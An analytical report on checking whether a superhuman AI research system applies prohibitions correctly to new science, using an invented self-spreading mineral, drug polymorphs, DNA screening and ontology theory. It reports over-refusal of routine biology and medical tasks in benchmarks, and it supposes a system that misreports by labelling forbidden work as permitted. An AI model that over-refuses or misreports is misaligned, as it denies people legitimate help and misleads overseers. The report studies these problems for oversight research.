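# Checking that a superhuman research system applies prohibitions correctly to new science

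## The overseers' problem and the terms it needs

Artificial intelligence systems now propose scientific hypotheses, write and run the code that tests them, analyse the results and draft the papers. Some research is dangerous enough that the overseers of such a system will want to forbid it, but they can only write the rule in terms of the science they know. If the system comes to understand more science than they do, it will discover methods they did not anticipate, and somebody will have to decide which of those methods the rule covers. The system is best placed to decide because it understands the methods, but its overseers must judge whether it decided correctly without fully understanding the methods themselves.

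In this report, a research system is an AI system that must apply prohibitions to new science, and its overseers are the people answerable for checking its decisions. A prohibition is a rule, written in the terms of existing science, that bars a kind of research or method. Nobody has yet tested how a research system with superhuman abilities handles prohibitions. The available evidence comes from theory and from experiments with present systems, so any claim that it applies to superhuman systems needs a separate argument.

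### An invented example

In an invented case, a prohibition bars artefacts that copy themselves outside containment. Its drafters had in mind robots that build more robots and engineered microbes that reproduce, either of which would be hard to call back once loose. A research system working on industrial minerals then finds a new phase of a common mineral. A phase is one of the arrangements that the same atoms can take, as graphite and diamond are two phases of carbon. The new phase converts the ordinary mineral into more of itself on contact. The system files the discovery under materials science and classes it as permitted.

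The system can give respectable reasons for concluding that the prohibition does not apply. The mineral has no genome, no stored instructions and no parts that assemble other parts, and chemists have long used seed crystals to start crystals growing in solution. The case for applying the prohibition rests on what happens later. A few grains leave the laboratory on somebody's shoe and convert the ordinary mineral in the ground to the new phase, and each converted grain can convert its neighbours. This is very close to what the drafters feared, although they had not imagined it happening this way.

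This example is easier for overseers than a real case might be, because "converts on contact" is an everyday description that a reader can quickly understand. A real research system might describe its discovery in terms of quantities that no overseer has ever used, and its account might contain no phrase that suggests copying.

### The mapping and its two errors

The system's mapping is its classification of each new method as forbidden, permitted or undetermined. *M(x)* is the class the system gives a method *x*, and *C(x)* is the class *x* would have if the prohibition were correctly applied. A wrong permission is a method for which *M(x)* is "permitted" and *C(x)* is "forbidden". In a wrong ban, these two values are swapped. The overseers can read *M*, but they have no list of the values of *C*. If they had one, they would not need the system's mapping. It is also hard to say what makes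 a value of *C* correct, since the drafters never thought about minerals. If the prohibition does cover the self-converting phase, as most people would probably say on first hearing, then the system has made a wrong permission.

The same example can illustrate a wrong ban. Suppose the overseers object to the mineral and the system responds by forbidding all seeded crystal growth. A seed crystal in a beaker also makes more of its own kind, but it stops when the dissolved material runs out and threatens nothing beyond the beaker. The ban would deprive chemists of an ordinary technique without improving safety. Overseers therefore have to track both errors together, because a system can avoid nearly every wrong permission by forbidding whatever faintly resembles copying. The third class, undetermined, is for methods that the rule and the known facts do not settle. The mineral would belong there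 if it converted its neighbours only under high pressure and nobody yet knew how often such pressures occur outside a laboratory press.

The errors come from a difference in ontology, meaning the set of kinds of things and properties that a person or system uses to describe the world. The drafters' ontology contained machines, organisms, parts and offspring, and "copy" had a clear enough sense among those things. The research system may instead describe the world in terms of lattice arrangements, energy barriers and the speed at which a boundary moves through a solid, with no category for "copy". To apply the prohibition, the system has to find something in its own ontology that corresponds to the word, and more than one candidate will fit the cases the drafters knew. Both "carries instructions for its own assembly" and "makes more of its own kind from its surroundings" fit the robots and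 the microbes, but only the second fits the mineral.

More exact drafting helps less than one might expect. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes a participant in a survey of 25 AI researchers who held that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less closely it matches the risk behind it. The participant was discussing limits on automated AI research, but the point applies equally to the mineral. A prohibition that listed robots and microbes by name would be easy to apply but would miss the new phase, while a prohibition on "anything that spreads" would cover the phase along with much harmless chemistry.

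### Obeying a rule and applying it correctly

Much of the existing work on enforcement concerns whether researchers obeyed a rule, which is a separate question from whether anyone applied the rule to the right methods. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) imagines an international agreement that halts the development of superintelligent AI and bans the research that leads to it. He catalogues 28 mechanisms that governments could use to check whether the signatories comply, including protected channels for whistleblowers, search warrants, interviews with researchers, auditors stationed inside AI companies and automated review of code. Even checking compliance is hard. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the algorithmic innovations behind two large language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less computing power than eight high-end chips provide, and he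 knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. He deliberately leaves open which research the agreement should ban.

The mineral would pass all of these checks that apply to it. The system registered its plan in advance as work on industrial minerals, and its records are complete. The staff who sign a statement that no banned research is under way believe it, and an inspector with a warrant would find the same files the overseers already hold. These checks compare what researchers did with a classification of what they were allowed to do, and here the classification is wrong.

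Scher's catalogue touches on the second question in places. When he discusses the registration of research plans, he observes that a violation would come either from someone evading the process or from the authorities misclassifying the research, and that the later effects of research are inherently difficult to predict. For automated code review, he gives a sample finding: "this code implements a novel training algorithm, thus constituting restricted research". An inspector can check the code for a novel training algorithm, but can conclude that the research is restricted only if someone has already settled what counts as restricted. Scher also notes that how easily monitors can classify what a computer chip is doing depends on how the agreement defines the restriction. If it banned all new training of AI models, monitors would only have to tell training apart from ordinary use, but he expects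 most realistic definitions to be harder to enforce. In Scher's setting, the people who enforce the boundary can at least ask experts who know the field. Classification error becomes the central difficulty once the research system itself sorts the methods in terms that its overseers do not share.

In practice, it can be hard to tell whether a system has disobeyed a prohibition or misjudged what it covers. A system that was rewarded in training for finishing projects may disobey by labeling prohibited work as permitted. A perfectly obedient system can apply the same label by mistake, so the overseers can't distinguish the two cases from the label alone.

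### Research that people have not checked

Overseers who cannot judge a classification directly might hope to check the research behind it, but evidence from 2026 offers limited encouragement. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed AI systems that do research, mainly in computing, to see what an outside reviewer could inspect. They read the papers on 24 working systems in full. Developers had released code for 83% of the systems, but had released the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run for only 38%. They also reported a method of checking that a result was new for only 38%. Ding and colleagues call this shortfall the verification gap. Nine of the systems had what they term closed-loop autonomy, but only one of the nine had its results validated by an external check inside the loop, and that system predates agents built on language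 models. Ding and colleagues treat the percentages as rough indications, because their two readers agreed less often about novelty checks than about released files. The survey also covers only what developers made public, so some may have done checks they did not report.

One of their background cases is similar to that of the invented mineral. A-Lab, a robotic laboratory, synthesised dozens of inorganic compounds, and later scrutiny of the claims about which phases it had made showed how much its success depended on identifying them reliably. Overseers of the mineral would likewise have to establish what the substance is before they could argue about the rule.

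Mathematics has firmer standards of proof than any laboratory science, but unchecked work has accumulated there too. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, outsiders had not verified many of the results, and the panel of mathematicians it consulted had not endorsed them. Within a day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a single sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised 14 others. According to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, a company representative said that about half of the results had been released without full verification.

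A partial remedy exists in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) describes ten results that OpenAI published on 1 August, each with a formal proof of this kind. Formal checking did not keep up with the output, and Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* puts the share for the October release at about 42% of the main results. The computer confirms that the conclusion follows from the formal statement, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the problem they meant. This matters for prohibitions because, even if a research system proved that its mineral satisfies a formal definition of "not self-copying", the overseers would still need to know whether the definition captures the drafters' concern.

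Some of the October papers were also hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a commentator describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. This is one reader's experience of one paper. Either poor writing or deep ideas could explain it, and someone who has to approve the work would find it hard to tell which.

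A third set of figures comes from Anthropic, which reported in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the scale, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). "Leads" means AL4, where the AI completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises. Anthropic placed none of the measured work at AL5. A person at AL4 still approves the output, but as Bodkin and colleagues point out, nothing in the definition requires that person to understand it. The measurement has a similar weakness, because Claude itself rated how far AI had automated the roughly 15,000 tasks Anthropic drew from internal records, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report.

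The company's monitoring figures show how little of its AI agents' activity people review. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that about 30,000 agents were at work on its main internal platform at any one time in August. An automated monitor screened each action before it took effect and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second automated system reviews activity afterwards and, according to Mint, flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50, or one in 2,000, go to people. These monitors look for the kinds of dangerous action an agent might take on the company's computers, which is a different task from deciding what class a discovery belongs to.

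OpenAI and Anthropic supplied their own figures, and Ding and colleagues worked from what developers chose to publish. The evaluation organisation METR has since assessed Anthropic from outside, though it measured the pace of research more than the checking of it. METR spent 11 weeks examining how far AI was speeding up the company's work. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarises the result as about two years of progress in one year, with human researchers still in control. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In all these cases, nobody asked the systems to decide whether a discovery fell into a forbidden class, so the figures establish a general shortage of checking but do not measure the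 accuracy of any mapping.

### Too much to check, and too hard to check

Most of these facts concern volume. Bodkin and colleagues argue that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before experts become unable to understand it, and the evidence from 2026 supports this. Volume has familiar remedies. An organisation can hire more reviewers, examine a random sample, or require the responsible staff to explain their work to an auditor, as Bodkin and colleagues propose. But a sample is informative only if the reviewer can judge the items in it. An overseer who receives the mineral report in unfamiliar terms may be no closer to a verdict after a free month of studying it.

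Scalable oversight refers to methods for supervising a system more capable than its overseers. Bodkin and colleagues trace the term to a 2016 paper by Amodei and others, who meant the effective use of limited human oversight in training AI models. By 2022, Bowman and others were using it for the supervision of systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. The later definition, which concerns overseers who lack understanding rather than time, is the one that fits a research system and its prohibitions. One proposed method is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a less capable judge. Bodkin and colleagues see progress on such methods in limited scenarios, but they know of no documented case in which a leading AI laboratory has used one in production.

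## What it means to apply an old prohibition correctly to new science

The system's verdict on the self-converting mineral can be right or wrong only relative to a way of reading the prohibition, which we call a standard. A standard *S* assigns each method *x* a verdict *S(x)* of forbidden, permitted or undetermined. A mapping is faithful to the standard when *M(x)* = *S(x)* for every method the system classifies. The correct class *C(x)* is shorthand for *S(x)*, so it has no definite value until somebody chooses *S*. If overseers ask for a faithful mapping without naming a standard, nobody can check whether the system's mapping is faithful.

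### Three standards applied to the mineral

The wording standard forbids a method if the rule's words describe it, as competent readers understood those words when the drafters wrote them. The harm standard forbids whatever would cause the kind of harm the rule exists to prevent. The drafters' standard forbids what the drafters would forbid if they understood the method.

Under the wording standard, the mineral is hard to classify because of two words in the ban on artefacts that copy themselves outside containment. A laboratory made the first grains, which favours calling the mineral an "artefact", but the later grains formed in the ground from natural rock. "Copy" is also hard to apply, because a grain imposes its arrangement on its neighbours without building anything. A careful reader would probably answer "undetermined". The harm standard forbids the mineral if the new phase spreads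 through ordinary ground and does damage there, for example by crumbling under foundations. The drafters would very likely forbid it too, since they feared things that nobody could recover once released.

With small changes to the example, the harm standard and the drafters' standard can give different answers. Suppose the new phase were as strong and inert as the old one, so that only a laboratory instrument could tell them apart. The harm standard would permit its release, because its spread would hurt nobody. The drafters might still object to releasing something irreversible based on current knowledge. Suppose instead that a robot in an open field builds one copy of itself, without the tools to build another, and then dismantles its own tools. The wording of the prohibition plainly forbids this, although the robot cannot spread.

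| Invented case | Wording | Harm | Informed drafters |
|---|---|---|---|
| New phase spreads and weakens the ground | Undetermined | Forbidden | Very likely forbidden |
| New phase spreads with no ill effect | Undetermined | Permitted | Possibly forbidden |
| Robot makes one copy in the open, then stops | Forbidden | Permitted | Could go either way |
| Seed crystal in a closed beaker | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |

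The standards also differ in how much overseers must take on trust. Overseers can do much of the work of applying the wording standard themselves, but it works worst for methods that the drafters never imagined. The harm standard works better for new methods, but somebody has to forecast what the method will do, and the best forecaster is the research system under examination. The test of what the drafters would say requires educating them about the new science, which nobody can do, so somebody has to guess their answer. The drafters might also disagree with one another, and a skilled explainer could steer them.

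### Crystals that spread in real life

*Disappearing Polymorphs Revisited* (Bučar, Lancaster and Bernstein, 2015) describes a real drug that behaved somewhat like the mineral. In 1996 Abbott Laboratories began selling ritonavir, an antiviral drug for AIDS, in capsules based on the only crystal form it knew. In 1998 a second form, more stable and less soluble, precipitated inside the capsules, which then failed their dissolution tests. As little as one part per million of the new form was enough to make a ritonavir solution crystallise in that form. Laboratories that had received the new form could no longer make the old one, and company officials said that within five or six weeks the new form had contaminated every place where the product was. Abbott temporarily withdrew the drug, leaving tens of thousands of patients without it. Regulators approved a new formulation in 1999, and the lost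 revenue was estimated at more than $250 million.

The invented prohibition does not clearly cover the second form. A drug crystal is an artefact, and this one escaped containment. It also turned dissolved drug into more of its own form, but every seed crystal does that, so the word "copy" does not help much in deciding the case. The harm standard gives different answers depending on how one describes the harm. The case fits if the drafters feared any uncontrolled spread that destroys something people rely on, but it fits badly if they feared spread that nobody could reverse. The crystal could convert only ritonavir, which exists only where people have put it, and chemists eventually learned to make the old form again, even in contaminated laboratories. Sacchi, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Crystal size, shape, and conformational changes drive both the disappearance and reappearance*,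 recovered it by grinding the drug in a ball mill. Both descriptions fairly summarise what worried the drafters, so overseers who adopt the harm standard still have to decide how broadly to describe the harm.

They also need to know what will happen, and in 1996 nobody knew that the second form existed. Iuzzolino, Kelly and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting the ritonavir crisis by revisiting the polymorph landscape*, asked whether present-day calculations would have revealed it. Their software generated possible crystal structures for the molecule and ranked them by energy. The structure matching the second form came out as the most stable at room temperature, 1.62 kilojoules per mole below the form Abbott was selling. From that difference they estimated that the drug's solubility would roughly halve, a serious warning for capsules that were already nearly saturated. The team already knew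 the answer, which made the exercise easier than a real forecast. They also concede that models of nucleation and growth remain poor, so chemists can predict that a crystal is possible without knowing whether or how fast it will appear. A research system that applied the harm standard honestly could face the same uncertainty and have to answer "undetermined".

In a case about another drug crystal, two courts read the same four words differently. GlaxoSmithKline held a patent on a form of the antidepressant paroxetine that contains water, and the central claim read "Crystalline paroxetine hydrochloride hemihydrate". Apotex, a maker of generic drugs, wanted to sell an older form, which moisture and stray seed crystals convert into the patented one. According to Bučar and colleagues, Judge Richard Posner accepted in 2003 that the conversion happens. But he read the claim as limited to commercially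 significant amounts and ruled that Apotex would not infringe it. The appeal court built on his findings of fact, according to UNCTAD (2020), the United Nations trade and development body. It held that the claim covered any amount, so Apotex's tablets would infringe it. Apotex still won, because the court also held the claim invalid on the ground that the older product must already have contained traces of the patented form.

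The judges had to decide whether the old words of a patent claim covered a crystal that makes more of itself, which is similar to deciding whether an old research prohibition covers new science. They had experts from both sides who could explain the chemistry. The judges disagreed about whether to read the words in light of the patent's commercial purpose, and more evidence about the chemistry would not have settled that.

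### Screening DNA by resemblance or by function

Companies that make DNA to order face a choice between standards when they screen orders to prevent anyone from obtaining the genetic material for a dangerous pathogen or toxin. The usual method compares each order with a list of "sequences of concern", which regulators and companies define mainly by the organism a sequence comes from. If the closest match is on the list, the software flags the order. This method resembles the wording standard, with listed sequences in place of words.

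*Beyond sequence similarity* (Abel, Alexanian and colleagues, 2026) argues that screening should consider what a sequence would do as well as what it resembles. Its 21 authors come from screening firms, government institutes, universities and Microsoft, and some of them build the tools they discuss. The paper points out that screening by resemblance flags harmless genes from regulated organisms and can miss a hazardous protein that resembles nothing on the list. AI design tools make the second error more pressing, because they can produce working proteins that differ substantially from any found in nature.

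Current screening tools perform well when judged against current screening recommendations. *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset* (Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues, 2025) reports a blinded comparison run by NIST, the American standards institute, in which every tool detected more than 95% of the sequences of concern and classified more than 97% of all the sequences correctly. NIST based the correct labels on those recommendations, so the scores do not measure how well the tools would recognise an unlisted hazard. Some of the remaining disagreements came from different definitions of a sequence of concern.

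Function-based screening, as Abel and colleagues define it, flags a sequence when its predicted molecular properties indicate that it could contribute substantially to poisoning or disease. The software therefore has to predict, for example, what shape the protein will take and what it will bind to. Abel and colleagues argue that such prediction is possible because working proteins are rare and are subject to the same physical constraints. A chain of 75 amino acids has more possible sequences than the observable universe has atoms, but fewer than one sequence in 10^11 may perform even a simple binding function. A working protein has to fold properly and hold particular chemical groups in precise positions. These requirements produce patterns that a model can learn and might recognise even in a protein with no natural relatives.

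The model only has to check a protein against a known list of harmful functions, not work out everything the protein does. It classifies each function as confidently excluded, probably present, or not ruled out because the evidence is too weak. Either of the last two results sends the order to human review. Abel and colleagues would begin with protein toxins, because biologists understand comparatively well how a toxin's structure produces its effect, and leave functions that depend heavily on the host organism until later.

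This is a proposal, and Abel and colleagues report no accuracy figures for a complete function-based screen. They say it is still unclear how well models will generalise beyond the natural proteins that dominate the training data, and that experts still need to agree on which functions, alone or in combination, the screen should flag. Once they do, the screen should detect a new protein that causes harm in a known way. But its list of functions would be written in the terms of existing biology, so if a research system discovered an entirely new way for a molecule to do harm, somebody would have to notice that the list needed a new entry.

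### Four failures behind a bad verdict

Even after overseers have set a standard, a bad outcome can have several causes, so it helps to separate the verdict the system reports, *M(x)*, from the verdict it reached internally, *B(x)*.

In a translation error, the system accurately reports a wrong conclusion, so *M(x)* equals *B(x)* but differs from *S(x)*. The mineral system would make this error if it took "copy" to mean "carries instructions for its own assembly". A system misreports when it reaches one verdict and gives another, so *M(x)* differs from *B(x)*. Where the rule leaves a case undetermined, the system fails if it answers "forbidden" or "permitted" as though the rule had settled it. A system can also apply a bad rule faithfully. A poison that never copies itself passes a rule against self-copying under all three standards, even if it could kill many people, because self-copying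 is the danger the rule addresses.

To check the mapping, overseers would work out *S(x)* independently for some methods and compare it with *M(x)*. This comparison can detect a translation error wherever they can establish *S(x)*. It can also expose a misreport that produces a wrong verdict, but overseers need evidence about *B(x)* to distinguish the misreport from an honest mistake. A system that misreports a mistaken belief may give the right answer by accident and pass the comparison. The comparison can detect false certainty about an undetermined case only if reviewers are allowed to answer "undetermined". If they have to choose between the other two classes, they will miss the false certainty when their guess matches the system's answer, and mistake an open question for an error when it doesn't.

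Checking the mapping cannot reveal that a faithfully applied rule is bad, because *M(x)* and *S(x)* agree. Overseers would have to examine the rule itself and the consequences of the permitted research. The standard they choose also affects which failure they find. If the system permits the spreading mineral, then under a narrow reading of the words it has applied a bad rule faithfully, and the drafters need to amend the rule. Under the harm standard, it has issued a wrong permission, and its developers need to correct the system.

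### How a goal loses its object

Even a system that knows more than a prohibition's drafters has to match their words to something in its own ontology. Alignment researchers call this task ontology identification. *Ontology identification problem*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, gives the standard example of a machine with unlimited computing power that must make as much diamond as possible. Diamond has an unusually precise definition, as carbon atoms each bound to four other carbon atoms, but the programmers may not know what carbon atoms ultimately consist of. Even if they do, they may be unable to find carbon atoms in the machine's internal model of the world. Overseers of a research system can have both problems at once.

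Suppose the programmers know only the physics of about 1900 and build a machine whose every hypothesis describes a universe of indivisible atoms. Its goal is to make diamonds, which they define as carbon atoms with four carbon neighbours. The machine then sees experiments that reveal nuclei and quantum effects, which none of its hypotheses can represent directly. Its simplest remaining explanation is that its observations come from a vast computer, made of indivisible atoms, that simulates quantum physics. It then tries to make diamonds in the universe surrounding that imagined computer and assigns no value to diamonds in our world.

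Common sense suggests that the machine should identify a carbon atom as a nucleus with six protons, plus its electrons, and keep pursuing its goal. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding and reports no known formula for it. Even the sensible rebinding raises new questions. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons, so whether a crystal of it counts as diamond depends on what the person who set the goal cared about. Arbital compares this to asking how far chimpanzees count as persons once we know that minds have parts and that chimpanzees have some of them. The word "copy" raises the same kind of question in the mineral case, even for someone who knows every physical fact.

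One commenter on the Arbital page objects that the problem is largely an artefact of the example. The commenter argues that nobody would build a capable system by writing a definition of diamond into a fixed model of physics, and that a system that had learned a word's meaning from experience could use the same ability to apply the word within a new theory. The objection is serious, especially now that language models learn words from their use. Learning this way makes the wildest failures less likely, but it helps less with borderline cases. If a system learned "diamond" from examples that predate the discovery of isotopes, none of those examples would have required anyone to decide whether carbon-14 counts.

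*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives a procedure for carrying an agent's goal into a new model of the world. An agent faces an ontological crisis when it replaces its model and its goal no longer has a clear meaning in the new one. In de Blanc's example, an agent must keep a region at a given temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects and may not appear at all.

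Let *O*₀ be the old model and *O*₁ the new one, each with a finite number of states. The goal is a function *U* that gives every old state a value. De Blanc looks for a translation *φ* from new states to old ones, so that the agent can value a new state *x* by translating it and applying the old goal, *U*(*φ*(*x*)). Since a new state may have no exact counterpart, *φ* can spread it over several old states as probabilities. His program searches for the *φ*, together with a translation in the other direction, that best match the two models' predictions about what the agent will see and what its actions will do.

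He tested this on an agent whose model of the world was a corridor with four places and whose goal was to stand at the right-hand end. The model was then replaced with one that had five places. The program matched the two ends correctly, so the agent still headed for the right-hand end. The new middle place had no exact counterpart, so the program split it almost evenly between the two old middle places, with probabilities of 0.503 and 0.496.

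The procedure can translate a prohibition instead of a goal. If the old rule had barred the second place from the left, the translated rule would forbid the new second place and half-forbid the new third one. The half-prohibition indicates that the structure of the two models does not settle whether the rule covers the third place. A person would next consult the reason for the rule, but the procedure has no access to it. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and says that it becomes impractical for large models, and nothing suggests that it would work on the ontology of a real research system.

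### Whether human categories survive

How often a system will meet such crises depends on how far its concepts depart from ours. The natural abstraction hypothesis holds that many kinds of mind studying the same world will arrive at roughly the same concepts, because those concepts reflect structure in the world. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) offers some everyday evidence for it. Babies learn a word from a handful of examples, which suggests that they can already pick out most of the things it might refer to. AI systems also appear to represent concepts that people recognise, and separately built networks seem to converge on similar ones.

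Wentworth and Lorell also prove when a concept is certain to carry over from one agent to another. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observable things, *X*₁ and *X*₂, but explain them with different hidden variables. Once either agent's variable is known, *X*₁ must give no further information about *X*₂. Alice can be sure that Bob's variable determines hers, whichever variable he uses, if and only if each observable alone determines hers. The condition is necessary because Bob might use *X*₁ or *X*₂ as his variable, and Alice's would have to be recoverable from either. Temperature meets the condition for two separate portions of a gas at equilibrium. We can determine the temperature from either portion, and once we know it, the molecular details of one portion give us no further information about the other. The theorem also covers small departures from these conditions.

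In the mineral example, the crystal phase of a fully converted lump roughly meets the condition, since it can be identified from any fragment. "Copies itself outside containment" does not meet it, because no fragment shows where the containment ended or what the drafters meant by copying. The theorem therefore gives more support for translating a prohibition's physical terms than for translating terms such as "containment" and "copies", which determine what it forbids. Translation may still be possible without the condition, but nothing guarantees it. The theorem also assumes that both agents make the same predictions, but overseers need help where the research system predicts better than they do.

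People usually attribute the opposing view to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth (2024) gives his best guess that Yudkowsky basically rejects the hypothesis and expects AI systems to think in fundamentally alien terms where it matters most. He quotes Yudkowsky's description of AI thought as "utterly alien on a staggering scale". Wentworth argues that if human concepts have no faithful translation into a system's own terms, the system cannot reliably follow instructions stated in them, and attempts to read its internal representations will find weak correlations at best. He gives this view a probability of about 10 to 20%.

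The first reply to the post, evidently by Yudkowsky himself, is more moderate. He would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI system. He expects its concepts to differ more from ours when they concern possible actions, and much more when their boundaries depend on the thinker's own workings, as with "easy to understand". He also guesses that he and Wentworth disagree more about whether developers can reliably make a system pursue an intended goal, even when its ontology contains a good match for it. Wentworth doubts that they differ much on that question.

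The two men therefore disagree less about crystals and electrons than the slogans suggest. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an essay hosted by the University of Chicago, instead distinguishes everyday concepts from theoretical ones. It argues that everyday categories such as dogs and chairs will survive, because a better predictor may have no better way to sort them, but that a more capable system would probably replace our theoretical concepts, much as physicists have replaced those of the ancient Greeks. That would be a problem for prohibitions, which often rely on the theoretical vocabulary of a particular science. The essay reports no experiments.

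Similarities between present AI systems can settle only part of this, because many of those systems learned from human writing and their concepts may resemble ours for that reason. A better test would train increasingly capable systems mainly on measurements of the physical world and check whether human concepts could still be recovered from their internal representations. The test cases would have to separate a concept from its near neighbours, as the mineral separates "makes more of its own kind" from "carries instructions for its own assembly". If recovery stayed accurate as capability grew, that would support the natural abstraction view, while a steady decline would favour Yudkowsky's. The test would have to include words like "containment" and "harm", since both sides already expect a system to have some concept of an electron.

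## Whether today's systems follow the hazard or the wording

Today's AI systems already decide which scientific requests are too dangerous to help with, and their decisions give some indication of how a research system might apply a prohibition. These decisions can depend on the hazard itself, meaning what a method would do, or on surface cues, meaning words or features that often accompany a hazard but don't make a method hazardous. Both lead to the same answer on most requests, because people asking about dangerous work tend to use alarming words. A high score on ordinary cases therefore doesn't show whether a system is responding to the hazard or to surface cues.

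People who search for dangerous research by keyword have the same difficulty. In 2025 a US executive order barred federal funding for dangerous "gain of function" research, which includes experiments that make a microbe more harmful or more transmissible. The blog post *Most gain of function research is not dangerous* (2026) summarises a review by Godbold and colleagues of some 20,000 papers that use the phrase in their title or abstract. Only 15 describe experiments that meet the federal criteria, and nearly three quarters involve no microbe and concern subjects such as mutations in human disease. The reviewers also found 62 papers in which researchers gave a microbe a new disease-causing function, and only 12 of those used the phrase. The post's author discloses having long worked with several of the reviewers.

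Lists of organisms have similar faults. The National Academies' *Policies governing dual use research in the life sciences are fragmented* (2017) describes a US policy based on 15 agents and toxins and seven types of experiment. The policy missed concerns in newer fields such as synthetic biology and sometimes constrained research that needed no oversight.

To show whether a system follows the hazard or the wording, a test needs pairs of tasks, one harmless but full of alarming terms and the other dangerous but blandly described. Let *h* be the share of hazardous tasks that a system refuses and *b* the share of harmless ones. On these pairs, the gap *h* − *b* is 100 points for a system that tracks the hazard perfectly, −100 for one that follows only the wording, and zero for one that refuses both kinds of task at the same rate. The self-converting mineral is an example of a blandly described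 danger, since nothing in a report on industrial minerals suggests copying.

### Hazards hidden in the data

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) is a test of this kind for AI agents that do biology. Fourteen specialists wrote its 107 tasks. Of these, 61 are routine analyses adapted from published research, and they often contain words that might trigger a filter. In one, the user asks for molecules that would bind to a snake toxin, as a team developing an antivenom might. The other 46 tasks describe fictional projects whose danger becomes clear only when the agent analyses the attached data. In one of these, the user makes an ordinary request for help producing a protein, but the sequence in the attached file encodes a toxin.

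The team tested ten models from four companies. Each ran inside a harness, the software that lets a model open files and use tools. Six models ran in two harnesses, making 16 configurations in total. Each configuration attempted every task three times, and 4,627 of the 5,136 runs produced a usable verdict. The configurations refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones. Nearly all of them refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones, so their gaps were negative.

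Across the 16 configurations, the two refusal rates had a correlation of 0.91. Wintermute and colleagues conclude that surface text triggers both kinds of refusal. The correlation alone is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the two rates would also rise together if some companies set a lower threshold for refusing than others, even if every system ranked the tasks sensibly. The negative gap is harder to explain by different thresholds. A system with a useful sense of the hazard should refuse the concealed toxin more often than the antivenom work, whatever its threshold.

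The two sets of tasks do not correspond exactly to wrong bans and wrong permissions. Wintermute and colleagues accept that a developer might choose to refuse some routine tasks, although this would be stricter than scientific journals' existing safeguards. It is also possible that an agent that helps with a hazardous task did not examine the sequence closely enough to learn what it was. Its help is still dangerous, but its mistake was failing to inspect the data properly, which shows little about how it would classify a hazard it had recognised.

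### Refusals by filters and refusals by models

A refusal can come from the model or from a filter that the company runs alongside it to block requests and answers. In most configurations, filters produced most of the refusals. For GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks, while the model declined 4%. Requests blocked by a filter show how the filter sorts methods, but not how the model would sort them.

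To test the models' own judgment, Wintermute and colleagues also told them that a task might raise a biosecurity concern and asked them to accept or refuse it and give a reason. GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly refused between 14.5% and 19.6% of the hazardous tasks, up from 13% when simply told to do the work. That is a gain of two to nine runs out of 138 (46 tasks with three attempts each). The team calls the result preliminary, because the filters blocked so many requests that few runs showed a model deciding for itself. Asking the models to judge may also have made them warier of all tasks. In one configuration, GPT-5.5 itself refused 20% of the routine tasks when asked to judge them, five times the share it refused when asked to carry them out.

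The newest model with published results of this sort appears to be Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) gave it eight sets of ordinary biomedical questions and counted refusals separately from mistakes. It refused between 8.0% and 99.4% of each set, while two earlier Claude models and GPT-5 refused almost none of the text questions. The highest rate came from a test of diagnosing rare diseases from lists of symptoms, where it refused 1,115 of 1,122 cases. Most of the refusals that persisted under a plainer prompt concerned inherited metabolic disorders in children. One subset contained three cases of Marfan syndrome, an inherited condition, and the model answered two and refused the third.

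A lack of knowledge does not seem to explain Fable 5's refusals. On one specialist examination, it outscored the other three models even with every refusal counted as a mistake. Of its 305 refusals on that examination, 266 contained no text, which suggests that a filter stopped the request before the model wrote anything. In the other 39, the model wrote substantial clinical reasoning before the system blocked it. Okonkwo and colleagues tested no hazardous questions, so they found many wrong bans but could not tell whether the same safeguards prevented any wrong permissions.

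### Hazards in plain view

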